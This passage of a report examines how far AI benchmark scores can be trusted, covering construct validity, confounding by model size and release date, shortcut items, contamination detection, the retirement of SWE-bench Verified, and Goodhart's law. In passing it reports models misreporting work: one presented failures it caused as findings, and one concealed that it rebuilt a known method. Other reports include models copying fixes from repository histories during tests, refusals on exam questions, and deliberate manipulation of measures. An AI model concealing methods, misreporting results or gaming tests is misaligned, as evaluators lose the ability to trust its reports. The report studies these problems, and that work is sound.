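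Freiesleben would build the network starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, under broad abilities like reasoning. Developers would make a benchmark for each task and use a weighted average of the results as the reasoning score. They would then check across many models that this score rises with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the score fails this check, either the benchmark or the theory may be wrong, and it's impossible to tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. The theory may also need changing, since it describes people.

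Borsboom objects to the whole approach because "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that any real cause will produce correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition.

That reply is weaker for language models than for people, because bigger and newer models are better at nearly everything. Reasoning scores would rise with working-memory scores across such models even if the two abilities were unrelated. The benchmark would also fail the check for independence from abilities that really are separate, because those scores would rise together too. A network of correlations can't show what a benchmark measures until researchers control for model size and age.

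Not every diagnosis needs a nomological network. If an accuracy study has shown that models above a certain score can break into a replica of a company's computer network, a regulator can act on the score without a theory of hacking ability. Messick's and Kane's account suits this case better, and Freiesleben accepts that it will matter more as attention turns to the legal consequences of scores. A nomological network is most useful for properties like "reasoning", where no single outcome would settle whether a model has the property.

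### What benchmark developers report

Bean and colleagues looked at how much of this evidence developers provide. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the property it set out to measure | 78.2% |
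| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with another benchmark of a similar property | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions contested, often because the property being defined, such as "harmlessness", has several possible meanings. They also found that 12.3% of the benchmarks took all their items from readily available data, such as existing school exams, and that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

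The shortage of statistical tests is a problem even for ranking models. On a benchmark of 200 items, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a three-point lead over another model may be due to chance. For diagnosis, comparing the benchmark with a more realistic setting matters most because it comes closest to checking criterion validity, and more than two-thirds of the papers lacked such a comparison.

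These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark may also be good even if its paper gives no evidence of validity, though the review shows that users usually can't tell whether it is.

### Model size and release date

Two recent studies used factor analysis to investigate what benchmarks have in common after accounting for model size or age. This method looks for a few hidden variables that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Psychologists developed it for human test results, where it typically finds a general factor common to all the tests.

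Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between puzzle sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzle sets shared. Model size predicted this factor fairly well (R² = 0.474, where 1 would be perfect prediction). Kearns concluded that the apparent general ability in such an analysis is best explained as a stand-in for size.

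Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. In simplified form:

$$\text{scores} = L \times \text{capabilities} + \text{error} \qquad \text{capabilities} = w \log n + \text{remainder}$$

Here *n* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, *w* is how strongly each capability grows with size, and *L* is how much each puzzle set draws on each capability. Kearns also stretched the score scale near its ends, because a multiple-choice score flattens out near the guessing rate and near 100%. Three factors then replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, reasoning with common sense, and puzzles with many steps.

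Kearns's results suggest that stretching the scale, rather than adding the size term, split up the general factor. Stretching the scale without adding size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size improved two standard measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity, but other measures of fit got slightly worse. The three new factors still follow size about as closely as the old one did. "General ability" in these data therefore depends a good deal on how the analyst scales the scores, which makes it harder to infer capabilities directly from a leaderboard.

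Kearns then tested whether the new capabilities predicted scores on a puzzle set left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method and 3.561 for size alone. The improvement over the rival method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one puzzle set.

Developers of the leading models rarely publish model sizes, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and covered twelve benchmarks. Four of them are "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools. Zhu tested whether these four measure anything beyond general test-taking ability, and set the hypotheses and thresholds before starting the analysis. Only 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) had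 scores on all twelve benchmarks.

One factor again accounted for most of the shared variation (74.5%), and it correlated with release date (R² = 0.505). Removing the date trend lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, but with so few configurations, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 points.

In a structural test, Zhu removed the date trend and checked whether the economic benchmarks still formed a factor of their own. Zhu kept only factors larger than random numbers would produce. Only the general factor was large enough, so the economic benchmarks failed the test.

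In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their simple average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but statistically clear, so the economic benchmarks passed. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the simple average did better than the three factors, but those methods fitted the data less well overall.

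Zhu concludes that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid should say which test it passed. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because three factors improved the predictions for the eight other benchmarks even more, on average, than for the four economic ones. The leaderboard does seem to measure more than one thing, but "economic ability" isn't clearly one of them. When the predictive test hid one economic benchmark, it kept the other three as predictors, and Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would have been a sharper test.

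Because scores are linked to release date, a benchmark can appear to diagnose a skill it doesn't measure. Suppose researchers collect models from the past three years, establish which of them can break into a company network, and check whether a legal knowledge benchmark identifies those models. The newer models will mostly have both the hacking skill and higher legal scores, so the benchmark will appear to have good sensitivity and specificity for hacking. Among models released in the same month, it might be useless. This is spectrum bias again, because including old models inflates the benchmark's apparent accuracy in the same way that including the healthiest patients inflates a medical test's. A study that compares models of similar age avoids most of this bias.

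### Answers without questions

Some benchmark questions can be answered without the ability they are meant to test. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, by the benchmark researcher shash42, describes a very simple program that was trained only on the answer options of multiple-choice tests and could often pick the right answer without seeing the questions. Test writers usually have to invent the wrong options, so the right one may stand out. At least half of MMMU Pro, a benchmark meant to require understanding images, can be answered correctly without the images.

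Items whose wording gives away the answer can produce a false positive. Suppose a visual reasoning benchmark has 200 items with four options each, and a model tests positive if it scores at least 60%. If the wording gives away the answer to 100 of the items, a model that can't process images could get those right and about 25 of the others by guessing. It would score about 62.5% and test positive for visual reasoning.

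Even if a benchmark's items contain a shortcut, a given model may not use it. Evaluators can check by running the benchmark with the images or questions removed and reporting that score next to the ordinary one. If a model scores nearly as well without the images, its ordinary score is little evidence that it can interpret them. Developers can also use a simple program to find suspect items and drop them before release, as was done for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Leaked test questions also inflate scores, but they are a separate problem, because shortcuts work even on items the model has never seen.

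Open-ended tasks can have shortcuts too. In PostTrainBench, an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) has ten hours on one chip to improve a small language model. People read its scores as progress towards AI that improves itself. According to shash42, the best agents mostly find online worked answers from a recent, stronger model and train the small model to imitate them. A laboratory trying to improve the world's strongest model has no stronger model to copy, so success at this is weak evidence of progress towards self-improving AI.

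A low score can be just as misleading. Some developers try their draft items on a leading model and keep only those it gets wrong. Even if the model solves 70% of the drafts, it will score zero on the finished benchmark, and journalists may report that AI can't do the task. But a new model of the same ability, whose mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, would score about 70%. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the jump would be smaller, but part of the early progress on such a benchmark may reflect only how its developers chose the items.

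### From the exam to the job

Exam scores can fail to predict performance at work even when the exam items have no shortcuts. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every one of their submissions or sent it back for revision if it had come from an employee.

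GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Most of the steps may have been fine, but the conclusion was invalid because the text limit had caused the failures.

The share of requirements a model meets can be much higher than the share of jobs it completes. Suppose a job has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently 95% of the time. It would complete only 36% of jobs without a fault (0.95²⁰). At 65% per requirement, it would complete about one job in 5,000. Real failures tend to cluster in the same jobs, so actual completion rates would be higher. Epoch's sample also leans toward hard tasks, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

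A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index. None met the employee standard, so ranking at the top of a capability index doesn't guarantee that a model can do this work. However, these results can't provide an estimate of the index's sensitivity, because that requires models that meet the standard.

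The best-known test of finished jobs is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Nearly all were bought from the professionals who had done the work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

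Judges accepted 2.5% of the work done by the best agent in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is weaker evidence of reliable judging when nearly all the work fails, because two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for its newest Fable model, gives results for four models on both this index and Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of very difficult academic questions. The models could use tools on the exam.

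| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |

The percentages in the two columns are not on a common scale, so the 33-point gap between Fable 5.2's scores does not measure how much worse it is at work than at exams. The first column gives the share of questions with a known answer that a model answers correctly, and the second gives the share of whole projects in which its work matches a professional's. The difficulty of each set also depends on its makers' choices. If Mazeika and colleagues had bought only projects that take an hour, the scores in the second column would probably be much higher, even with the same models.

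The scores also depend on the tools, budget and restrictions a model is tested with. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an earlier round of the Remote Labor Index, says that Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project while its rivals could spend $50, partly because it cost more to run. Its agent also had a second AI play a demanding client and check its work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the same model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and that its standing on benchmarks fell significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. Fable 5.2 was tested with its safeguards on, and these pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models.

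Comparing models within each column is safer, and it shows how poorly exam scores predict results on the freelance projects. Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra by 10.5 points on the exam but by only half a point on the projects. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by only 6.5 points on the exam but completes nearly twice as many projects. GPT-6 Astra scores below Fable 5.1 on the exam but above it on the projects, although that lead amounts to about seven projects and could easily be chance. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that a given gain on the exam can accompany almost no gain on the projects or a very large one.

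The Remote Labor Index covers only part of remote work. It excludes work that involves dealing with other people, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that judges can't easily inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming). The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance platform that supplied most of the projects. The index's score, the automation rate, also gives a $50 job the same weight as a $10,000 one. Half the projects cost $200 or less, so if the 41.3% that Fable 5.2 completed had been the cheapest ones, it would have done at most about 14% of the work by value. Its score means that it can complete about two in five of these projects to a professional standard, which is impressive, but not that it can do two-fifths of remote work.

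## What does data contamination do to a score, and can scores reveal it?

A model can also do well on a benchmark because its training data included the items. This contamination produces false positives when people use the benchmark to detect a skill. Outsiders would also like to detect contamination itself from a model's answers, because developers rarely publish their training data.

A modest leak is enough to change a diagnosis. Suppose a model would get half of a benchmark's items right if it had seen none of them, and gets 95% right of those it has seen. If *c* is the share of items that leaked, then

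$$\text{score} = 0.50\,(1-c) + 0.95\,c = 0.50 + 0.45\,c$$

The score passes a threshold of 60% once *c* exceeds 0.22, which takes 45 items out of 200.

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 20 had a dangerous skill, and the benchmark had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Suppose leaked items lift another 98 harmless models over the threshold, along with one of the two dangerous models that the benchmark had missed. Specificity falls to 80% and sensitivity rises to 95%. A positive result is now right in 19 cases out of 215, or 8.8%, compared with 15.5% before. A negative result is right in 784 cases out of 785, slightly more often than before, because a model that fails a test whose answers it may have seen probably lacks the skill.

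Contamination inflates some models' scores more than others', because developers train on different data and newer models have had more chances to be trained on an old benchmark. A higher threshold would correct much of the error if the inflation were equal, but no single threshold suits models whose scores are inflated by different amounts.

### What the model may have seen

In the simplest kind of leak, benchmark items and their answers appear word for word in the training text, usually because someone posted them online. Translated or reworded items are harder to find because they share few exact phrases with the originals, but learning their answers can still help a model answer the originals.

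Training data can also contain the solution to a benchmark item without containing the item itself. Many coding benchmarks are built from real bugs in public software, and the fixes for those bugs are public too. A developer could delete every copy of the benchmark from the training data and still train the model on the fixes, or on release notes that describe them.

Developers also train models on the same kind of task that a benchmark uses, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it malpractice, and it involves no leaked items.

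| In the training data | Sensitivity at a fixed threshold | Specificity at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exact items with answers | Rises a little | Falls |
| Reworded or translated items | Rises a little | Falls, probably by less |
| Solutions without the items | Rises, mostly through items that are unfairly hard | Falls |
| Practice on the same kind of task | Rises, because an unfamiliar format no longer hides the skill | Falls if the condition is broader than the practised task |

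### Practice without leaks

Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors measured how much such practice is worth. They took 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants, and split them at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind. Then they fitted the equation

$$\text{accuracy} = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + \text{noise}$$

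Here *C* is the amount of computation used in training, *r* is the score from random guessing, and *c*ₑ is the point at which models start to beat that score. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU (multiple-choice questions testing knowledge of many subjects) and 19.1 points on GSM8K (school-level maths problems).

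They then trained every model on the same extra data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks. Older models gained a lot from the extra training and newer ones gained little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already trained on similar data.

To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created the gap on purpose. They trained some of the older models on the practice questions, which put those models 8.6 points ahead on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. Training all the models further on practice questions closed the gap again.

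Another experiment provides evidence against memorised items as the main cause. On ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common-sense endings to short passages), evaluators usually check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead when tested this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The questions were the same in both formats, so a model that had memorised the answers should have had some advantage in both.

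Whether the newer models' higher scores are false positives depends on the condition the test is meant to detect. If the condition is "can answer multiple-choice questions about law", practice helped give the models that ability. If it is "knows a lot of law", a newer model that has practised may pass even though it has no more legal knowledge than an older model that fails. Giving every model equal practice before the test should reduce both false positives and false negatives, but evaluators can do this only for models they can train.

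### Looking for leaked items

Developers can search their own training data for benchmark material. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on training models to work at a computer's command line, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The search leaves out the benchmarks' reference answers, so it could miss a training task that contained only a solution. It also doesn't cover the text the model had learned from before those tasks.

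Outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. One method is to write new items that match the old ones and look for a drop in the score. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), from the data company Scale AI, did this for GSM8K with about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k. In the final version of the study, scores fell by up to 8 points for some models but very little for many of the leading models of the time.

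Nobody knows how sensitive this method is in general, but the number of items limits its sensitivity. With 1,200 items in each set and a true accuracy of 80%, chance can produce a difference of about 3.2 points either way. Memorising an item raises its expected score from 80% to at most 100%, so a model could have memorised about 16% of the old set before the expected drop exceeded this margin of error.

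The larger difficulty is making the new items equally hard. The drop in the ImageNet retest probably came from slightly harder images, and the same problem arises with medical questions. *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of generating new diagnostic cases from old ones. GPT-5 averaged 73.8% on the original cases and 74.3% on a version made by an existing method that mostly rewords them. It scored 67.7% on the paper's own version, which adds misleading details, such as a patient who has already settled on the wrong diagnosis. Other models lost up to 15% of their original score. These losses mostly reflect the misleading details rather than contamination. A steady score after rewording doesn't rule out contamination either, because a model may still recognise a reworded case.

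*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2024) uses the order of a benchmark's items to detect contamination. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than a random one. The test compares the probability the model assigns to the items in their published order with the probabilities it assigns to many shuffled versions. The tester sets the false positive rate, so at the usual 5% level, specificity is 95%.

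The sensitivity of Oren and colleagues' method depends on how often a test set appears in the training data. When they planted ten test sets in a small model's training data, the method detected all seven that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. It is therefore good for confirming contamination but poor for ruling it out. It also misses paraphrases, leaked solutions and files shuffled before training. It requires the model's internal probabilities, which many companies don't release.

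Membership inference methods estimate whether a single text was in the training data, typically from how confidently the model predicts its words. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested several such methods on models with public training data. For most kinds of text, the area under the ROC curve stayed below 0.6, little better than chance. Much of the higher performance reported in earlier work arose because the texts in the training data were older than those outside it, so a method could do well by recognising old text, whether or not the model had trained on it.

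Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that existing methods could at first detect leaks from the stage when a model learns from worked examples. A short period of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, then hid most of the signal. Most methods also did about as well as guessing when a model that could already reason well was trained on leaked items as a last step. A clean result from these methods is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated.

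### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers removed tasks they considered unfair, and developers soon reported scores on it in most major model releases. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

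Part of the reason was that many of the tasks were still unfair. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct fix fails if it uses another name. If no honest attempt could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest honest score on the full set of 500 would be 83.6%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%.

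Faulty tasks like these can help detect contamination, because a model that has seen the real fix can supply the required name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was introduced in about version 4.1 of Django, the software in question. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9%).

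The Django case also shows how hard it is to define contamination. The model seems to have learned about the parameter from release notes, which any professional who uses Django might read. This is legitimate knowledge of Django, but it gives away part of the answer.

OpenAI then tested more directly whether models had memorized the tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task and its official fix, and had it prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for details over up to 15 turns. One AI judge rated how much each model reproduced, and another checked strong cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks.

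Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and returned the description and the exact correction, which is very hard to explain without a leak. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but these were in the public software before the official fix deleted them, so the quotation shows that Opus had learned the old code, not necessarily the fix. OpenAI reports no trial on a model known never to have seen the tasks, so the probe's specificity is unknown. Its sensitivity is also unknown, because a model may use memorized material that it fails to reproduce when probed.

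OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same probe found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. OpenAI's later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. AI-assisted reviewers flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers flagged 34.1%.

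The best pass rate on those tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is higher than one would expect if the broken tasks were impossible. On the lower estimate, 72.6% of the tasks are sound and another 4.1% have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, for a total of 76.7%. The best model must therefore have passed some tasks whose faults should have made correct fixes fail. It may have remembered what the tests required, or it may have guessed, since an overly strict test rejects many correct fixes but not all of them. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable as written and offered the same two explanations.

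Models can also find a solution during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' stored histories. Searching the training data would not reveal this copying. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels that older benchmark "Flawed".

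### A research test whose answer got out

Epoch AI encountered contamination while its researchers were still writing up InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not been trained on the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

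Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Owen and Bye accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

By then GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had been released. Their training data probably included the paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for SDPO by name but never mentioned it in its write-up, and Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorisation. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments.

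These two models already knew the idea and only had to carry it out, so Astra's higher score is poor evidence that it is better at inventing. Astra is also a newer and stronger model, which makes it hard to say how much remembering the idea raised its score. Owen and Bye made a fairer comparison by keeping the model the same and changing only what it knew. They gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short of the original result. Failures like this are more informative than the successes, because a model that can't match SDPO even when given the method is unlikely to be held back only by a lack of ideas.

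### Zhu's audit of ten benchmarks

If one benchmark has leaked, a model should look better on it than on other benchmarks. Psychologists look for a similar pattern in exams, called differential item functioning, where people of equal ability from two groups perform differently on the same question. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies this idea to whole benchmarks, as part of an attempt to measure how fast a given level of AI capability has become cheaper.

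Zhu first combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability estimate, θ, for each of 782 models. The formula for model *m* on benchmark *k* is

$$\log\frac{s_{mk}}{1-s_{mk}} = a_k(\theta_m - d_k - \gamma_k c_m) + \text{error}$$

where *s* is the score as a proportion, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The last term belongs to the test for differential functioning. It uses *c* to mark which group a model belongs to, and γ is the amount by which the benchmark is harder or easier for that group at equal capability. If including γ improves the fit by more than chance would, Zhu flags the benchmark. Scores near 100% bunch together and can imitate this effect, so Zhu added a curve to allow for that first.

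The audit focused on ten "anchor" benchmarks, which have enough scores from before and after July 2024 to connect old models with new ones. Zhu had planned to compare models released before a benchmark's publication with those released after it. This is the right comparison for contamination, because a model can't have trained on a benchmark that didn't exist yet. But seven of the ten benchmarks were older than nearly all the models. MMLU, for example, had 215 later models and no earlier ones. A second test therefore grouped models by calendar year of release.

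| Anchor benchmark | Before and after publication | By calendar year | Main source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | too few models | flagged | developers |
| WinoGrande | too few models | flagged | developers |
| ARC | too few models | flagged | developers |
| HellaSwag | too few models | flagged | developers |
| GSM8K | too few models | flagged | developers |
| GPQA Diamond | too few models | flagged | Epoch AI |
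| MATH Level 5 | too few models | not flagged | Epoch AI |
| OTIS Mock AIME | flagged | not flagged | Epoch AI |
| WeirdML | flagged | not flagged | outside leaderboard |
| METR Time Horizons | flagged | too few models | outside leaderboard |

The second test flagged six of the nine benchmarks it could be applied to. Chance probably doesn't explain this, since nine tests at the 5% level would produce about half a false alarm on average, and all six p-values were about 0.001 or lower. Leaks are one possible explanation, but practice is another. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice alone gave newer models a lead on MMLU and GSM8K, two of the six. The source of the scores may also matter, because developers choose their own prompts and settings. They supplied most of the scores for five of the six flagged benchmarks, but for none of the three that weren't flagged.

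The two tests also disagree on OTIS Mock AIME and WeirdML, the only benchmarks with enough models for both tests. Only the first test flagged them. Nobody has measured the sensitivity or specificity of either test, which would require models with benchmarks deliberately planted in their training data, as in Oren and colleagues' experiment. If leaks had raised every benchmark's scores equally, the estimate of θ would absorb the increase and the audit would not detect it. Zhu accepts that the audit cannot show the unflagged anchors to be clean.

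These flags were the first part of a longer audit that follows Kane's idea of checking every step from a score to its use. Zhu concluded that the first step, from scores to capability, fails. The second, from these benchmarks to capability in general, remained unproven because too few models had scores on the same tests. The third, to outside evidence, passed because θ rose with release date (a rank correlation of 0.88) and agreed with Epoch AI's own index (0.93). Zhu calls this the least informative result, since almost any competent measure would pass. A stricter check against individual questions failed, and the correlation dropped to 0.098 on chess puzzles. The last step was to check whether θ is precise enough for a price index. It was most precise for the strongest models, where Zhu had expected it to be least precise, because those models have scores on more tests.

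### Same order, different distances

Zhu then removed the six flagged benchmarks and re-estimated everything. The old and new capability rankings of the 496 models with prices had a correlation of 0.998. The estimated fall in prices between January 2025 and July 2026 changed much more. Zhu calculated this fall in three ways, which differ in how they treat the uncertainty in θ.

| Treatment of uncertainty in θ | Yearly price fall, all ten anchors | Yearly price fall, six removed |
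|---|---|---|
| Random draws of plausible values (planned in advance) | 40% | 29% |
| Estimates pulled towards the average for their release period | 53% | 30% |
| Estimates taken at face value | 59% | 32% |

The change is statistically clear in the second and third rows. In the first row, which is the planned analysis, the margin of error includes zero change. The change also doesn't confirm that the six benchmarks were contaminated, because they were selected for removal using Zhu's own test.

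The calculation shows why the order of models mattered so little. Zhu's price index uses the relation

$$\log(\text{price}) = \alpha + \beta\,\theta + \text{month effect}$$

in which β is the extra price of one more unit of capability. The month effects track the price of a model of fixed capability. Taking the estimates at face value, average list prices rose by 0.07 a year on the log scale, while the improvement in the models on sale was worth 0.96 a year. Prices adjusted for quality therefore fell by 0.89. Without the flagged benchmarks, the average gain in capability was nearly the same (1.55 standard deviations instead of 1.48), but the typical β dropped from 1.00 to 0.48. The improvement was then worth only 0.46 a year. β depends on how far apart the models are, and a ranking contains no information about that.

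Contamination preserves rankings when it adds roughly equal points to all models, or when the extra points mostly go to models that were already ahead. Suppose three models would score 50%, 58% and 70% without leaks, and leaks add 0, 4 and 10 points, raising the scores to 50%, 62% and 80%. The order is the same, so the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, but the gap between the lowest and highest scores has grown from 20 points to 30. With a threshold of 60%, the second model has also changed from negative to positive.

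Rankings become unreliable when two similar models have had different exposure, and a correlation of 0.998 can hide a fair number of such cases. With 496 models, it corresponds to a typical move of about nine places. That is tiny compared with the distance between the best and worst models, but it could easily reverse the order of two neighbours, which matters to someone choosing between them. The two rankings were also bound to agree to some extent because they share the other 58 benchmarks, which supply nearly four-fifths of the scores. If leaks had distorted those benchmarks as well, both rankings could be wrong in the same way.

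## What happens when developers or models optimise for the score?

Leaked items can raise a score by accident, but developers also raise scores on purpose. This makes a benchmark unlike a medical test, since a patient's blood doesn't change because a doctor has set a threshold. Developers choose between versions of a model by their scores, and training reinforces whatever earned a high score, including tricks. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) writes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Benchmarks mostly test the easily measured abilities, so even without tricks, scores can rise faster than the broader skill.

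### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four mechanisms behind it that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished.

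In regressional Goodhart, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck and other irrelevant factors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A developer who publishes the best of twenty benchmark runs is similarly selecting partly for luck.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relation that holds for ordinary scores fails at very high ones. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI dropped, is a possible example. A higher score usually meant better programming up to 83.6%, which may be the highest score a model could reach without knowing requirements that the faulty tasks didn't state. Any gain above that would reflect knowledge of those requirements rather than better programming.

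Causal Goodhart arises when the score and the skill rise together without one causing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so an AI judge that prefers long answers may grade a benchmark quite well at first. If a developer then trains a model to write longer answers, its score on that benchmark goes up but its answers get no better.

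In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately manipulates the measure. The 2022 paper's experiments were not expected to capture this because the models in them weren't capable enough to do it, but newer models are.

### Publishing the best of twenty versions

Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, all equally good, and each would answer 70% of all possible questions of some kind correctly. The benchmark has 200 items, so chance gives the scores a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The highest of twenty independent scores is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

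$$70 + 1.87 \times 3.24 \approx 76$$

The developer publishes 76%, although no version is better than 70%. On 200 fresh items, the winner would score 70% on average.

The effect on a diagnosis can be larger. If the threshold is 75%, one version has about a 7% chance of passing by luck, but at least one of the twenty has about a three in four chance. The benchmark's specificity for models like this one drops from 93% to about a quarter, even without a leak or cheating by the model.

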